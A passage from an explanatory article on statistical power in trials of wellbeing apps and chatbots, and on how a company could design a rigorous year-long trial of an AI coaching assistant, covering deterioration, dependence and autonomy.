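The trial in the middle row would need about 5,800 people in total. The British trial had 2,302, and only about 256 of them were in the hobby group. If the advice had raised deterioration from 7% to 9%, comparing that group with everyone else would have had about a one in five chance of detecting it. Recruiting more people into the advice conditions would have raised that chance to at most about one in four, because 256 people are too few to establish how many would have deteriorated without the advice.

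The equal split suited the researchers' other questions. To test personalisation, for example, they could compare roughly 1,000 people with about 1,000 others. They based the sample size on similar studies, without a formal calculation. Their finding on individual harm is reassuring about a large effect, because the trial would probably have detected a rise from, say, 7% to 12%, but it could easily have missed a rise to 9%.

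The Mexican trial offers better evidence because it had almost 1,000 women in each group. Severe depression was less common among those with the app (7.5% compared with 10%), and so was severe anxiety, which makes it unlikely that the app made many women severely ill. But these are net figures. If the app brought four women in 100 out of severe depression but caused it in one other, the total would still fall by three. Counting the women in each group who got worse since the start of the trial would help to reveal such harm.

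Small trials can also find signs of harm that they are too small to confirm or rule out. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined the Rosie trial, those with the chatbot later reported 40% more complications of pregnancy than those in the book club, with an interval from 2% to 92%. The difference did not appear when the researchers analysed the whole year of surveys together. According to Gallagher, it might be due to chance, an initial imbalance between the groups, or Rosie's users noticing and reporting more symptoms. Chance is a likely explanation because the trial had several secondary outcomes, but the result shouldn't be dismissed without a larger study.

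### A test for Judith's assistant

A company could test an assistant like Judith's as follows. It would have to settle all seven points before the first person signs up.

1. Choose the outcomes and publish them. The main one could be the WHO-5, a short wellbeing questionnaire used in both the British and the Mexican trials, measured after six months. Sleep, steps and savings would be secondary. If researchers test 12 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, a useless coach has a 46% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one of them. The company also has to define deterioration in advance, so that it can't pick a flattering definition later.

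2. Include an active control. One group would get the full assistant. A second would get the same tracking and a friendly chatbot, but no targets, unasked comments or advice about their goals. A third would get nothing until the study ended. The second group shows what the coaching adds, and the third shows whether the whole product is better than nothing. Researchers have run a trial along these lines. According to ReachMD, they randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, and after 12 weeks the AI group was less anxious than the therapy group.

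3. Follow people for a year, with surveys after one, three, six and 12 months. In the British trial, the early gap in wellbeing had gone within three weeks, and in the Mexican trial the benefit for stress halved between the first month and the sixth. The surveys must include people who have deleted the app, since they may be the ones it hurt. In Mexico, 82% of participants answered the six-month survey. At that rate, ending up with 2,900 people in each group means starting with about 3,500, or some 10,600 in total. A university would struggle to pay for that, but a company with millions of users could manage it.

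4. Count how many people deteriorate, both overall and in a few groups named beforehand, such as people with insomnia or a past eating disorder. If 5% of participants have had an eating disorder, each group of 2,900 will contain about 145 of them. Detecting even a doubling of deterioration, from 10% to 20%, takes about 200. The researchers would therefore have to recruit extra people with this history and have clinicians watch over them. The list of subgroups should be short, because each one is another opportunity for a false alarm.

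5. Take the assistant away. After six months, the researchers would switch it off for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare everyone again at 12 months. If those who lost it keep their gains, the skills have lasted. If they fall back to the level of people who never had it, they still needed the help, much as people need their glasses. If they fall below that level, the assistant has probably left them less able to cope alone. The Mexican trial included a version of this. After three months, half of the women with access lost everything except the mood diary. Those who kept the full app used it for about an hour longer and did no better. But most of the women had stopped using Mindsurf by then, so the comparison tells us little about people who rely on an assistant every day.

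6. Measure autonomy and self-criticism at every survey. The questions would cover whether people's goals feel like their own, whether they feel free to refuse a suggestion and how harshly they judge themselves after missing a target. The company should state in advance how much worsening would count as failure, even if sleep and steps improve. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations would be strict but practical, since about 1,600 people per group are enough to test it. In Mexico, the women's confidence in their ability to cope and their sense of control over their lives rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. People can feel in control while software steers them, however, so the researchers should also observe what they do. After the switch-off, they could ask people like Judith to plan a week on their own and see how it goes.

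7. Decide when to stop. An independent board would check the deterioration figures during the trial. Five checks at the ordinary 5% level would give about a 14% chance of a false alarm, so the board needs a stricter threshold, such as a gap of three standard errors. With 1,700 people reporting in each group, it would halt the trial if about 10% were deteriorating with the coach and 7% without. Someone in danger can't wait for the board. In the first pilot of Rosie, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, the chatbot sent emergency information when it detected a possible health emergency, and a clinical social worker contacted the user within 24 hours.

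A small company can't recruit 10,600 people, but it could run a trial with about 175 in each group, which is enough to detect an average benefit as large as Mindsurf's. It would then have to state that the trial could detect only large benefits and harms.

Software companies have a better objection, which is that they may replace the language model twice during a year-long trial, so the results would describe a product that no longer exists. Freezing the assistant for the year would solve this but leave participants with outdated software, possibly including known faults. As a compromise, the company could fix the rules for targets and messages, which determine much of the coaching, and allow updates to the model after a short safety test. After release, the company could also ask volunteers to let it switch off the coaching for a few randomly chosen months each year. If Judith volunteered,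 she would get some winters with the bedtime reminder and some without, and the company would keep learning whether people like her do better with it.
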